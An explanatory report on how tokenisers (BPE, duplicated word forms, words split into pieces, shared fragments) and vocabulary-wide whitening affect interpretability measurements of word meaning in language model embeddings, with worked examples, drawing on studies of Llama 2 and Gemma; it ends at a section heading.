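# How tokenisation affects measurements of meaning in language models

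## Tokens, words and the vectors that stand for them

A language model is a program that predicts text. A separate procedure, the tokeniser, first splits each sentence into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or symbols. The model then looks up a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token, and everything it computes about the sentence starts from those vectors.

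Researchers who look for meaning inside language models study the same vectors. They ask, for example, whether the names of animals lie close together, or whether the step from "king" to "queen" runs in the same direction as the step from "man" to "woman". These questions are about words and the concepts they express, but the vectors belong to tokens. Words and tokens often coincide, but tokenisers split many words into pieces and store many others several times. A researcher who ignores this can mistake an effect of the tokeniser for a fact about meaning.

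### How a tokeniser builds its vocabulary

Developers fix the vocabulary, the complete list of tokens a model can read and write, before they train the model. They usually build it with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) describes as the de facto standard for large language models. BPE began as a way to compress data. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to machine translation in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Translation systems of the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and struggled with names, compounds and other rare words.

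The procedure starts with every word in the training text written as a row of characters, followed by a symbol for the end of the word. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs, joins the most frequent pair into one new symbol everywhere, and counts again. Pairs never span two words, and the only setting is the number of rounds. The sample code of Sennrich and colleagues starts from a corpus of four distinct words: "low", which occurs 5 times, "lower" (2), "newest" (6) and "widest" (3). The table shows ten rounds on this corpus, with a slash for the end of a word. When pairs tie, the earliest in the list is joined.

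| Rounds done | low (5) | lower (2) | newest (6) | widest (3) | Next pair to join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | l o w / | l o w e r / | n e w e s t / | w i d e s t / | e + s (9 times) |
| 1 | l o w / | l o w e r / | n e w es t / | w i d es t / | es + t (9) |
| 2 | l o w / | l o w e r / | n e w est / | w i d est / | est + / (9) |
| 3 | l o w / | l o w e r / | n e w est/ | w i d est/ | l + o (7) |
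| 10 | low/ | low e r / | newest/ | wi d est/ | wi + d (3) |

At the start, "e" and "s" appear together nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest", so they are merged into "es". The next two rounds add the "t" and the end-of-word marker. Each merge changes the counts for the next one. For example, "w" and "e" first appear together eight times, more than "l" and "o", but six of these pairs disappear when the "e" in "newest" becomes part of "es". After ten rounds, the two most frequent words are single tokens and the two rarer ones are still split into several tokens.

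The result looks partly like grammar because "est" is the English superlative ending, but the algorithm uses only counts. It would make the same merges if someone replaced each letter with an arbitrary symbol. On words outside the corpus, these ten merges sensibly cut "lowest" into "low" and "est", but they also cut "west" into "w" and "est", neither of which has a meaning in that word. *The Morphemic Origin of Zipf's Law* (2025) points out that many frequent strings are not morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words), and that many morphemes are not among the most frequent strings. Raw frequency also favours pairs whose parts are merely common. *Significance-Gain Pair Encoding for LLMs* (2026) tries to correct this by testing whether two symbols occur together more often than their separate counts would predict. Unigram tokenisation, an alternative to BPE, produces tokens that align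 better with morphemes, but it is harder to implement and developers seldom use it.

BPE still produces whole words, because words are strings that recur. In *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024) trained BPE tokenisers with increasingly large vocabularies and found that the tokens changed from letters to word parts to words. With 700 tokens, the opening of *Alice in Wonderland* was split mostly into words, along with endings such as "ion" and phrases such as "she had". The phrases could form because this tokeniser, unlike most, did not first split the text at spaces. Zimmerman and colleagues stress that the procedure is nonetheless "entirely agnostic" to meaning. Vocabulary size matters to anyone who studies whole words, because a word that is a single token in one model may be split into three in another. Sizes vary widely, and *Incremental BPE Tokenization*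 (2026) lists 32,016 tokens for CodeLlama, 128,000 for Llama 3.1 and 262,144 for Gemma 3.

### How tokenisers mark the start of a word

A tokeniser also has to record where words begin so that the text can be rebuilt from the tokens, and conventions for this differ. Google's BERT uses WordPiece, which puts "##" in front of any piece that continues a word. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "johanson", which becomes "johan" and "##son". WordPiece also splits words differently, taking the longest token that matches the start of the word, then the longest that matches the start of what remains, and so on.

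Most recent models attach the space to the word after it. The SentencePiece software (Kudo and Richardson, 2018) writes the space as a low bar, "▁", and treats it like any other character, so "Hello world." can become "Hello", "▁wor", "ld" and ".". Attaching the space makes " dog" and "dog" different tokens. The first is used for the word in running text, and the second for the same letters at the start of a line, after a quotation mark or inside "bulldog".

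*Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (Land and Meister, 2026) measured the resulting duplication. In cl100k, a tokeniser from OpenAI, the phrase "to be or not to be" uses two different tokens for "to", because only the second "to" has a space before it. Capital letters add more forms ("the", "The", "THE"), so one word can have up to six. Of the 10,000 most frequent English words, cl100k stores 3,784 whole, in 4.2 forms on average. A vocabulary may also store " together", with a leading space, as one token but split "together" into "to" and "gether". In cl100k, 5,178 words are whole in one of these forms and split in the other.

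Each form has its own vector, which the model learns only from that form's occurrences, so the rarer form of a common word can receive as little training as a rare word. Land and Meister trained small models on tokenisers without most of this duplication, and the models predicted English and Russian text slightly better, though not Korean. The gain was under 2 per cent, so duplication seems to harm a model only slightly. It is a more immediate problem for a researcher who needs one vector for "together", because there are several candidates and no obvious choice.

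### A word without a vector

Some words have no token that could stand for the whole word. Llama 2, a model from Meta, splits "northeastern" into "_n", "ort", "he" and "astern", where the underscore marks the space. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* to show that the pieces may have little to do with the word. None of them corresponds to "north" or "east", and "he" and "astern" are unrelated English words. Capitalisation can also change the number of tokens, as with "Hawaii", which is two tokens in Llama 2 with a capital letter and four without.

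The meaning "lying to the north-east" belongs to the whole word, but the vocabulary has no vector for it. The model can evidently still process the word, because its layers combine the pieces (a process called detokenisation). But a study of the vocabulary's own vectors has no single vector to look up for that word. Many such studies include only single-token words, which avoids the problem but changes the sample of words.

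### Embeddings, unembedding vectors and hidden states

Even a word with exactly one token has several vectors, because a model represents tokens differently at different stages. A token enters the model as its embedding, a fixed row in a table with one row per token, so " bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about money. The model then computes hidden states from the embeddings, one per token position in every layer. Hidden states depend on context, so the one at " bank" can differ between the two sentences. The model compares the final hidden state with an unembedding vector for every token in the vocabulary to determine which token is likely to come next.

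Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write the last step as

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y)).

Here x is the text so far, y is a possible next token, λ(x) is the final hidden state and γ(y) is the unembedding vector of y. The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. To turn the scores into probabilities, the model divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials over the whole vocabulary (the softmax function). If " dog" scores 2 and " cat" scores 0, the model gives " dog" about 7.4 times the probability of " cat", since exp(2) ≈ 7.4. Park and colleagues call λ(x) an embedding, but this report uses the term only for the vector by which a token enters the model.

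Some models use a single table for both input and output. GPT-2, BERT, Gemma and the smaller Qwen3 models do this, while Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the larger Qwen3 models keep separate tables. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found that a shared table resembles an output table more than an input table. They compared two versions of OLMo-1B, one with a shared table and one with separate tables, and fitted a linear map to align the vectors. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the shared table then scored 0.72 against the other model's unembedding vectors and 0.53 against its embeddings. The two versions also differed in training data, but a second pair of models gave the same ordering. Measurements of Gemma's embeddings therefore probably reflect, in large part, how the model predicts the next token.

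### Looking for meaning in the vectors

The most common way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, the inner product divided by the two lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|).

Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of two vectors and is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposites. It depends on the scale of each coordinate, which the model's predictions do not determine. For example, the unembedding vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate of every unembedding vector by 3 and dividing the first coordinate of every final hidden state by 3 leaves all inner products between hidden states and unembedding vectors unchanged, so the model's predictions stay the same. But the two vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. Park and colleagues prove the general version and conclude that there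 is no obvious reason for ordinary angles between unembedding vectors to reflect meaning.

A concept direction uses differences between words. If the model represents the contrast between male and female as a direction, then γ("queen") − γ("king") should be parallel to γ("woman") − γ("man"), and similar pairs should agree. The softmax formula explains why this would matter to the model's behaviour. Divide the probability of "queen" by that of "king", take the logarithm, and the sum over the vocabulary cancels:

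log [P("queen" | x) / P("king" | x)] = λ(x)·(γ("queen") − γ("king")).

So the further the hidden state lies along this direction, the more the model favours "queen". The derivation treats every word as a single output, which Park and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. The formula can't be applied to "northeastern" in Llama 2, because the model has no γ for that word.

A linear probe is trained on labelled examples. The researcher collects hidden states h from, say, French and English text and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high for French and low for English. If the probe succeeds on new text, the hidden states contain, in a simple form, information that separates the two groups, but this does not show what that information is. If the French texts in the sample were mostly about men, the probe could learn that too. A probe can also be trained to read out something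 other than meaning, as Feucht and colleagues did when they trained theirs to identify neighbouring tokens.

Finally, researchers need an independent account of what words mean, and they usually use WordNet, a lexical database that Princeton University first released in 1985. Each entry is a sense, so synonyms share an entry and a word with several meanings appears in several. "Is a kind of" links arrange the nouns in a hierarchy, which leads from "dog" through "canine", "carnivore" and "mammal" to "animal". Researchers can use WordNet to list the words for a concept and to predict which concepts should lie close together. Its senses don't match tokens one to one, since "mole" is one spelling for an animal, a spy and a spot on the skin, while one sense of "dog" corresponds to " dog", "dog", " Dog" and other forms.

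A cluster of word vectors may contain only variants of the same word. In *Kronecker Embeddings*, Shravan (2026) looked up the nearest neighbours of "run" among the embeddings of six recent models. Most were variants of "run" that differed only by a capital letter, a space or a punctuation mark. In DeepSeek-V3, all five nearest neighbours were such variants, rather than related words like "running" or "runner". The study tested only a small sample of words. The variants also mean the same as "run", so their closeness is compatible with embeddings being arranged by meaning. But an analysis that counts each variant as a separate word would find a tight cluster without having compared two different words.

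A tokeniser can affect a measurement even when the model has learned nothing. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) scored untrained models that give every token the same probability, using bits per byte, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. On English web text, a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored better than smaller and larger ones, purely because of how the tokeniser cut the text. Bits per byte does not measure meaning, but the same doubt applies to measures that are supposed to. When words form a pattern in a model's vectors, something other than their meaning could have produced it.

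## Choosing which tokens stand for a word

Researchers who compare word meanings first have to choose which tokens to look up, and this choice can affect the result. Many words have no token of their own, and most common words have several. Some tokens also form part of other words, so their vectors do not stand for only one word.

### Words that drop out

Studies of the vocabulary's vectors usually include only single-token words. Park and colleagues did this in their study of Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They used pairs such as "king" and "queen" to test whether concepts correspond to directions among the unembedding vectors. "Prince" and "princess" would make another good pair, but Llama 2's tokeniser splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no unembedding vector of its own and the pair has to be left out.

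The vectors of the two pieces cannot fill the gap. The probability of "princess" is the probability of "prin" times the probability of "cess" after "prin". If "prince" is a single token, the comparison between the two words becomes

log [P("princess" | x) / P("prince" | x)] = λ(x)·(γ("prin") − γ("prince")) + log P("cess" | x, "prin").

For "queen" and "king", the right-hand side was one inner product, between the hidden state and the difference of two word vectors. Here the first term compares "prince" with "prin", a fragment that can also begin other words. The second term depends on a different hidden state, which the model computes only after processing "prin", so no single direction between two vocabulary vectors captures the contrast.

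Many of the pairs in the study come from the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka published in 2016 and which lists 50 pairs for each relation. Park and colleagues used it for 18 of their 27 concepts and ended up with 398 pairs, an average of 22 per concept. The numbers vary widely:

| Relation from BATS | Example | Pairs used |
|---|---|---|
| noun to plural | album, albums | 63 |
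| verb to past tense | accept, accepted | 47 |
| verb to third person | accept, accepts | 32 |
| adjective to comparative | bad, worse | 19 |
| male to female | actor, actress | 11 |
| adjective to superlative | bad, worst | 9 |
| verb to noun in "-tion" | compile, compilation | 8 |
| verb to adjective in "-able" | accept, acceptable | 6 |
| adjective to adjective with "un-" | able, unable | 5 |

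There are more than 50 plurals, probably because BATS lists regular and irregular plurals separately. Almost all the past tenses remain, but few of the pairs whose second word adds "un-", "-able" or "-tion" do. Such words are often long and comparatively rare, so a tokeniser is more likely to split them. The smallest set in the study has four pairs and matches pronouns with possessives ("he", "his"). ChatGPT-4 wrote that list, and English has few pronouns.

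Park and colleagues average the differences within a concept to estimate its direction, and they test each pair against the average of the others. For the "un-" adjectives, that average uses only four pairs. Even so, pairs lined up with the average much better than random pairs of words did for every concept but one of the 27, the relation between things and their parts, such as "bus" and "seats". However, five pairs of common words are weak evidence about the 45 "un-" pairs that dropped out.

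### Why the remaining words are common

BPE stops after a fixed number of rounds, so a word becomes a single token only if its last two pieces occur together often enough to be merged before then. Vocabulary size therefore works roughly like a frequency threshold. However, BPE counts strings rather than words, so a rare word can become a single token if its letters also begin many common words.

In Llama 2, the threshold excludes quite ordinary words. These examples come from Park and colleagues and Feucht and colleagues:

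| Word | Tokens in Llama 2 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| princess | prin, cess | 2 |
| dramatic | dram, atic | 2 |
| patrolling | pat, rolling | 2 |
| Calgary | Cal, g, ary | 3 |
| Hawaii | Hawai, i | 2 |
| hawaii | ha, w, ai, i | 4 |

Feucht and colleagues also contrast "fish", which is a single token, with "salmon", which is split into pieces that include "mon". General names are often more common than specific ones, so a single-token sample of a category probably contains too many general names. This could matter for research on hierarchies of concepts, where the specific names form the lower levels.

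Nava and Wyart (2026) still used the filter in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They kept only WordNet nouns that match a string in Gemma's vocabulary and have a single meaning within the set of candidates. If the word for an intermediate concept failed these conditions, they removed it and joined the words below it to the next eligible word above. If "canine" failed, for example, "dog" would move one step closer to "carnivore". The model's vocabulary can therefore change distances in the WordNet hierarchy, which researchers use because it is independent of the model.

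The effect on Nava and Wyart's main assumption seems small. They assume that words closer together in the hierarchy appear near each other in text more often, and they found this pattern with both the original and the shortened distances. Their vocabulary and corpus did limit the size of the hierarchies they could test. They sampled trees in which every concept has two subtypes, and the deepest trees with reliable sample sizes had three levels below the top, for a total of only 15 words each.

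Being a single token can also raise the probability a model gives a word, apart from any effect of the word's frequency. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) estimates this effect by comparing strings that only just made it into the tokeniser's vocabulary with strings that only just missed it. Models gave a string significantly more probability when it was a single token than when it was split, and the gap grew during training. Most of the experiments used fairly small models trained on English. If the effect also holds in Llama 2, the product of the probabilities of "prin" and "cess" would not be fairly comparable with the probability of "prince".

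### How frequency changes length and angle

The softmax formula shows how a token's frequency can affect its vector. In a model with separate input and output tables, each position in the training text moves the unembedding vector of every token y by a small amount, proportional to

(1 − P(y | x)) λ(x) if y is the next token,

−P(y | x) λ(x) if it is not.

This rule is for plain gradient descent, the simplest training method. The rule pulls a common token's vector towards the hidden states of the many contexts in which that token comes next. Very rare tokens get nearly all their updates from the second line, which pushes their vectors away from hidden states in general. Because these pushes are similar, the vectors can end up close together even if the tokens' meanings are unrelated.

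A token's frequency also affects the length of its embedding. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which frequent tokens had significantly shorter embeddings than rare ones. It also plots embeddings during the training of Pythia-410m, a small open model. The five most frequent tokens stayed within a smaller region than the five least frequent, but ten tokens are too few to establish a general pattern.

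Longer vectors have more influence on an average, even though cosine similarity ignores length. Suppose a researcher represents a concept by the mean of two vectors at right angles, one of length 1 and the other of length 3. The mean has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the longer vector and only 0.32 with the shorter one. If rarer words have longer vectors, they will have more influence on a concept vector that is a simple average.

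Angles can carry information about frequency too. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) uses word frequencies to calculate an "average" hidden state, which would make the model predict each token as often as it occurs in the training text. By the softmax formula, the inner product of this hidden state with each unembedding vector must equal the logarithm of that token's frequency, plus a constant. The study then removes different directions from the average state, using the unembedding matrix's spectrum, which ranks directions by how strongly the matrix stretches vectors along them. Removing directions at the edge of the spectrum affected frequent tokens much more than infrequent or random ones.

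This suggests that frequent tokens have something in common along a limited set of directions, which could affect similarity scores. In an invented example, two unrelated words have the vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The first two coordinates represent meaning, and the third represents how common the word is. The cosine is 0.5, even though the words have no overlap in meaning. If the second word were rare and its third coordinate were −1, the cosine would be −0.5.

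Park and colleagues have more direct evidence from Llama 2. One of their 27 concepts is frequency itself, for which they used 32 pairs of common and less common synonyms, such as "bad" and "terrible". These pairs also shared a direction, though it may partly represent intensity, since "terrible" is a stronger word than "bad". The direction appeared even though the single-token filter limited the rarer synonyms to moderately uncommon words.

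*Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) tracked these effects through training. It used representational similarity analysis, which measures how similar each pair of words is in the model and compares the results with similarities based on another property, such as meaning. Semantic and grammatical structure emerged early, but frequency influenced the arrangement of the embeddings throughout. Later training mainly refined the relationships between different forms of rare words. The researchers recommend further work to isolate effects that go beyond frequency.

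These findings make it risky to compare single-token animal names with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The animal names are fairly common whole words, while the random tokens include fragments, symbols and rare strings. A classifier that separates the two groups may partly have learned to recognise common words.

### Several tokens for one word

When a word has its own token, it often has several. A study of animal words could use " dog", "dog", " Dog", " dogs" or all of them. Taking one token per word counts each word once, but the researcher must then decide which token to take.

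In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied how WordNet categories appear in Gemma's unembedding vectors. They used only space-prefixed tokens because, they explain, these carry the full meaning of a word when the model generates the next word. This choice also excludes tokens that occur in the middle of a word, such as the "he" in "northeastern", but it leaves out whatever the model has learned about words with no space before them, such as those at the start of a line or after a quotation mark.

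No fixed choice of upper or lower case works for every word. A study restricted to lower-case tokens would lose "Austria" and "Vienna", one of the country-capital pairs in the Llama 2 study. A study restricted to capitalised tokens would often have to use the rarer form of an ordinary noun. Llama 2 splits "Hawaii" into pieces in both spellings, so any single-token analysis has to leave it out, and a researcher who uses the pieces instead gets a different set of vectors for each spelling.

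Differences in capitalisation can also accidentally affect the measured direction for a concept. The French–German pairs in the Llama 2 study include "ami" and "Freund", which both mean "friend". German capitalises its nouns, so the difference between the two vectors reflects a change of case as well as language. The same is true of "April" and "avril" in the English–French pairs. Park and colleagues used an inner product designed to prevent overlap between independent concepts, but their capitalisation direction still overlapped with every language direction except French–Spanish. They suggest that different capitalisation rules may be the reason.

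Using all of a word's forms avoids an arbitrary choice and provides more data. Some questions are about the forms themselves, as with the 63 pairs of nouns and their plurals. In their WordNet study of Gemma, Park and colleagues added plurals, verb tenses, and upper-case and lower-case forms to each category. They then kept every category with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories.

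A category can pass the 50-token threshold with far fewer than 50 different words. A noun can contribute four tokens, such as " dog", " dogs", " Dog" and " Dogs", so 13 such nouns are enough. A verb with four forms can contribute eight tokens, counting capitalised versions, so seven such verbs are enough. Many words will have fewer forms in the vocabulary, and most categories probably contain more words than these minimums. But the number of tokens still overstates the independent evidence about a category, and a word with many forms influences the concept vector more than a word with one.

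### Variants in the training and test data

To find out whether a category has a consistent direction, researchers estimate a vector from some of the category's words and test it on the rest. If the remaining words also score highly, the vector seems to represent the category rather than just the words used to estimate it. This evidence is weaker if the test set contains variants of words in the training set.

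In the WordNet study, Park and colleagues put 70 per cent of the words of each category in the training set and 30 per cent in the test set. They do not mention keeping forms of the same lemma together. If they assigned each token at random, a test token with k forms in the category has a chance of about

1 − 0.3^(k−1)

that at least one of its other forms is in the training set. This is 70 per cent for a word with two forms, 91 per cent for three and 97 per cent for four.

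A test can appear to confirm a category that does not exist if forms of the same word are in both the training and test sets. For example, an arbitrary "category" might contain 13 unrelated nouns, each with four forms. Gemma's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, so it is easy to find a direction along which all of the roughly 36 training tokens score highly. If " dogs" is in the test set and lies close to " dog", which is in the training set, it will probably score highly too.

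Variants of a word often lie close together, as Shravan found for "run". The usual shuffle control cannot show whether high test scores come from the category or from these variants. It reassigns the vectors at random, which makes " dog" as unrelated to " dogs" as to " cat", so the high scores disappear in either case.

Words in a WordNet category have related meanings, so they could support a common direction even without variants. The categories are therefore not necessarily an artefact, but a high test score does not show how much related meanings and variants each contributed. Splitting the data by lemma would remove the overlap between variants but leave fewer independent items to test.

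### One token for several words

A token can also be both a whole word and part of other words. Park and colleagues give the example of the French words "bas" and "est", which they translate as "down" and "east". In Llama 2, the same tokens begin the English words "basalt", "basil", "basin", "estuary" and "estrogen", among others. They could leave out "princess", but they write that this second problem "cannot be handled" and adds a lot of noise to their results.

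The training rule above explains the noise. Each time "bas" comes next, training pulls γ("bas") towards the current hidden state. That hidden state may come from a French sentence about a low price or a geology text about volcanic rock, and the vector has to give "bas" a high score in both settings. When researchers subtract γ("down") from γ("bas") to estimate the direction from English to French, some of the difference may come from English words that start with "bas", such as "basalt" and "basil".

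Using only space-prefixed tokens would not solve this. It would remove pieces from the middle of a word, but "bas" begins "basalt" and "est" begins "estuary". The filter for single-token words does not help either, because "bas" passes it. The filter may even favour such cases, because about 90 per cent of Llama 2's training data is English, so a French word is more likely to become a token if the same letters also begin English words.

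A token that is never used as a fragment can still stand for several words. French "est" means "east", but it is also the very common verb form "is". "Chat" means "cat" in French and an informal conversation in English, and a tokeniser that stores the string whole uses the same token for both. Restricting the data to one language removes overlap between languages but not within a language. Nava and Wyart exclude words with more than one meaning among their candidates, which reduces the ambiguity for nouns in WordNet. Their rule does not exclude a word just because its token also begins other words.

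The problem is hard to remove because each token has only one unembedding vector for all its uses. A researcher could count how often each token continues into a longer word and leave out those that do so most often, but this would shorten lists that are already short. The uses are easier to separate in hidden states, which depend on the surrounding text.

### What changes with a larger vocabulary

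Vocabularies have grown considerably since Llama 2. A larger vocabulary includes more whole words, so fewer drop out. Feucht and colleagues found indirect evidence of this when they used the same 500 Wikipedia articles to search both Llama 2 and Llama 3 for groups of tokens that the model seems to treat as a unit. They found about 1,800 groups for Llama 2 and about 900 for Llama 3, whose vocabulary is four times as large. Split words and names made up 44.9 per cent of the groups for Llama 2 but only 5 per cent for Llama 3, where longer expressions such as "gold medalists" were more prominent. The researchers attribute the shift to vocabulary size. But their method misses most split words in both models, so the figures do not measure how many words each tokeniser splits.

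The single-token words that a larger vocabulary adds are rarer than those in a smaller one. A word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank (Zipf's law), so a vocabulary with room for four times as many whole words extends to words about a quarter as frequent. A study can then cover more of the language, which reduces the bias in its choice of words, but the wider range of frequencies adds bias to comparisons between their vectors.

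A larger vocabulary can make the problem of variants worse. A small vocabulary may store only " dog", while a larger one can also store "dog", " Dog" and " dogs". If a researcher includes every form, a category can gain tokens without any new words.

The effect of a larger vocabulary on shared tokens depends on which tokens are added. If "basalt" gets its own token, it no longer contributes to the vector of "bas". If the added tokens are for other languages, more words in those languages can be compared, but more spellings may also have unrelated meanings in different languages. Because a multilingual vocabulary divides its tokens among languages, its total size is a poor guide to how many English words it keeps whole. Studies of different models can therefore use the same word list and the same rules but measure different sets of words.

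## How the vocabulary shapes distances and angles

The measured similarity between two tokens can depend on the other tokens in the vocabulary. Training leaves the angles between token vectors partly arbitrary, and a common remedy is to rescale the vectors using statistics from the whole vocabulary. The similarity of " dog" and " cat" then depends on thousands of tokens unrelated to animals.

### Why training does not fix the angles

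Rescaling a coordinate, as in the earlier example, is only one of many changes that affect angles but not predictions. Training gives no reason to prefer one of the resulting sets of vectors, because it adjusts vectors only to improve the probabilities they produce. Park and colleagues give the general form. Take any invertible matrix A and any fixed vector β, and replace

γ(y) by Aγ(y) + β, and λ(x) by A^(−T)λ(x),

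where A^(−T) is the transposed inverse of A. The inner product that scores token y becomes

(A^(−T)λ(x))·(Aγ(y) + β) = λ(x)·γ(y) + λ(x)·A^(−1)β.

The added term λ(x)·A^(−1)β is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax function and every output probability stays the same.

Even a shift by β alone can greatly change the angles between word vectors. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but adding (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), whose cosine is above 0.99. Comparing differences between word vectors avoids this problem, because β cancels in γ("queen") − γ("king"), although the matrix A remains.

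Parallel directions remain parallel whatever A is, so it is meaningful to ask whether "king" to "queen" runs parallel to "man" to "woman". The inner product of a hidden state with a difference between two token vectors also does not depend on A. Park and colleagues used such inner products to test their French–Spanish direction on a few hundred passages from Wikipedia. That direction separated the two languages, while the male–female direction did not. But when two directions are not parallel, the model's probabilities do not determine the angle between them.

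### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues therefore require the inner product to put the directions of causally separable concepts at right angles, and they call such an inner product causal. Two concepts are causally separable if each can change without the other. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot change from English to both French and Russian at once.

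Any inner product can be written as uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every non-zero vector a positive length. The ordinary (Euclidean) inner product has M = I, the identity matrix. Finding a causal M directly would require reliable directions for very many concepts, so Park and colleagues add an assumption about the vocabulary. Under this assumption, learning that a randomly drawn token is French should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman.

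Each concept W also has a second direction, λ_W, in the space of hidden states. Adding λ_W to a hidden state makes W more likely without changing the probability of concepts separable from W. For separable concepts W and Z, the scores λ_W·γ and λ_Z·γ are assumed to be uncorrelated when γ is the vector of a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary.

The formula follows in a few steps. Suppose the vectors have d dimensions and there are d mutually separable concepts whose directions span the space. Scale each direction to length 1 under M and make them the columns of a matrix G. Because the columns are at right angles,

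GᵀMG = I, and so M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.

Park and colleagues prove that λ_W is M times the concept's direction among the unembedding vectors. The d scores of a token are therefore GᵀMγ. If they are uncorrelated, their covariance matrix is diagonal:

GᵀM Cov(γ) MG = D⁻¹, and so Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ.

Here Cov(γ) records how much each coordinate varies over the vocabulary and how the coordinates vary together, and D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. If D = I, then Cov(γ) equals GGᵀ, which is M⁻¹. The causal inner product becomes

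⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ′.

These assumptions are strong. Llama 2's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so the proof needs 4,096 mutually separable concepts, but the study measured only 27 concepts, not all of them separable. Setting D = I is also a choice of convenience, because the right-angle conditions leave d numbers undetermined and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing them. The separable concepts in G are at right angles for every permitted D, but the choice of D affects the angles between related concepts, which studies of word meaning often examine.

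Park and colleagues checked the assumption on Llama 2's whole vocabulary. Scores for male–female and English–French were uncorrelated, while scores for two changes of verb form were correlated. However, these results are not independent evidence for their inner product, because the covariance of two concepts' scores is the causal inner product itself. With λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W, that covariance is γ_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ_Z, so the results had to agree with the angles they had already measured.

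### Whitening depends on the vocabulary

Using the causal inner product is equivalent to multiplying every unembedding vector by Cov(γ)^(−1/2) and then taking the ordinary inner product. The multiplication is called whitening, and it gives the vocabulary's vectors variance 1 in every direction, with no correlations between coordinates. Researchers still use the causal inner product, as in *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which applies it to concepts in several languages.

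Whitening does solve the problem of arbitrary angles. If another version of the model has the vectors Aγ + β, its covariance matrix is A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and for any two directions u and v

(Au)ᵀ (A Cov(γ) Aᵀ)⁻¹ (Av) = uᵀCov(γ)⁻¹v.

All equivalent versions of a model therefore give the same result. This is a strong argument for whitening, but the result now depends on which tokens are in the vocabulary.

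For example, two concepts have the directions (2, 1) and (2, −1). The table shows how much their cosine after whitening varies across three vocabularies. Here, diag(4, 1) means that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances 4 and 1.

| Vocabulary covariance | Directions after whitening | Inner product | Squared length of each | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 1) | (2, 1) and (2, −1) | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |
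| diag(4, 1) | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| diag(16, 1) | (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) | −0.75 | 1.25 | −0.6 |

The two directions are the same in every row before whitening, but after whitening the concepts look similar, unrelated or opposed depending on the other tokens. The vocabulary need not be extreme for this to happen. Suppose both coordinates have variance 1 among ordinary words, and a quarter of the vocabulary consists of code fragments whose first coordinate is 4 higher on average. If the fragments are otherwise spread out like the words, the variance of the first coordinate rises from 1 to 4 and the cosine after whitening falls from 0.6 to 0.

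Cov(γ) gives every token equal weight. In Llama 2, " the" counts as much as "cess", a Cyrillic letter, a piece of code or a token that the model hardly saw in training. A common word with several forms counts once for each form. Two models could represent the same words in the same way and still have different whitened angles if one tokeniser was built on more code or more languages.

Park and colleagues draw tokens uniformly from the vocabulary because separable concepts, such as language and gender, can be correlated in ordinary text, and the assumption would then fail. But a vocabulary is not a neutral sample of concepts either, since BPE selects strings by their frequency.

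Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, argue for weighting each word by its frequency. They point out that "the" is about a million times as frequent as "isotropy", although each has one row in the table of word vectors. When they drew 50 words uniformly from a vocabulary, they got mostly rare ones such as "skookum", "rubato" and "monocyte". A sample from running text contained "the" several times.

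They then tested both kinds of whitening on a standard task that compares similarity scores for pairs of sentences with human ratings. With GloVe, an older set of word vectors, the score was 46.2 without whitening, 52.2 with uniform whitening and 66.9 with frequency-weighted whitening, so the choice of weights can matter more than the decision to whiten. Word2vec vectors scored 56.0 with uniform whitening and 66.5 with frequency weighting. Both sets contain vectors for whole words, and the task concerns sentences, so the gain may not carry over to the token vectors of a large language model.

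In the example with code fragments, weighting tokens by frequency would undo most of the change. If the fragments are a quarter of the vocabulary but only 1 per cent of the text, the first variance is about 1.16 and the cosine is 0.55. A researcher would still have to decide which text to use for counting the tokens.

### Ordinary and causal angles in Llama 2 and Gemma

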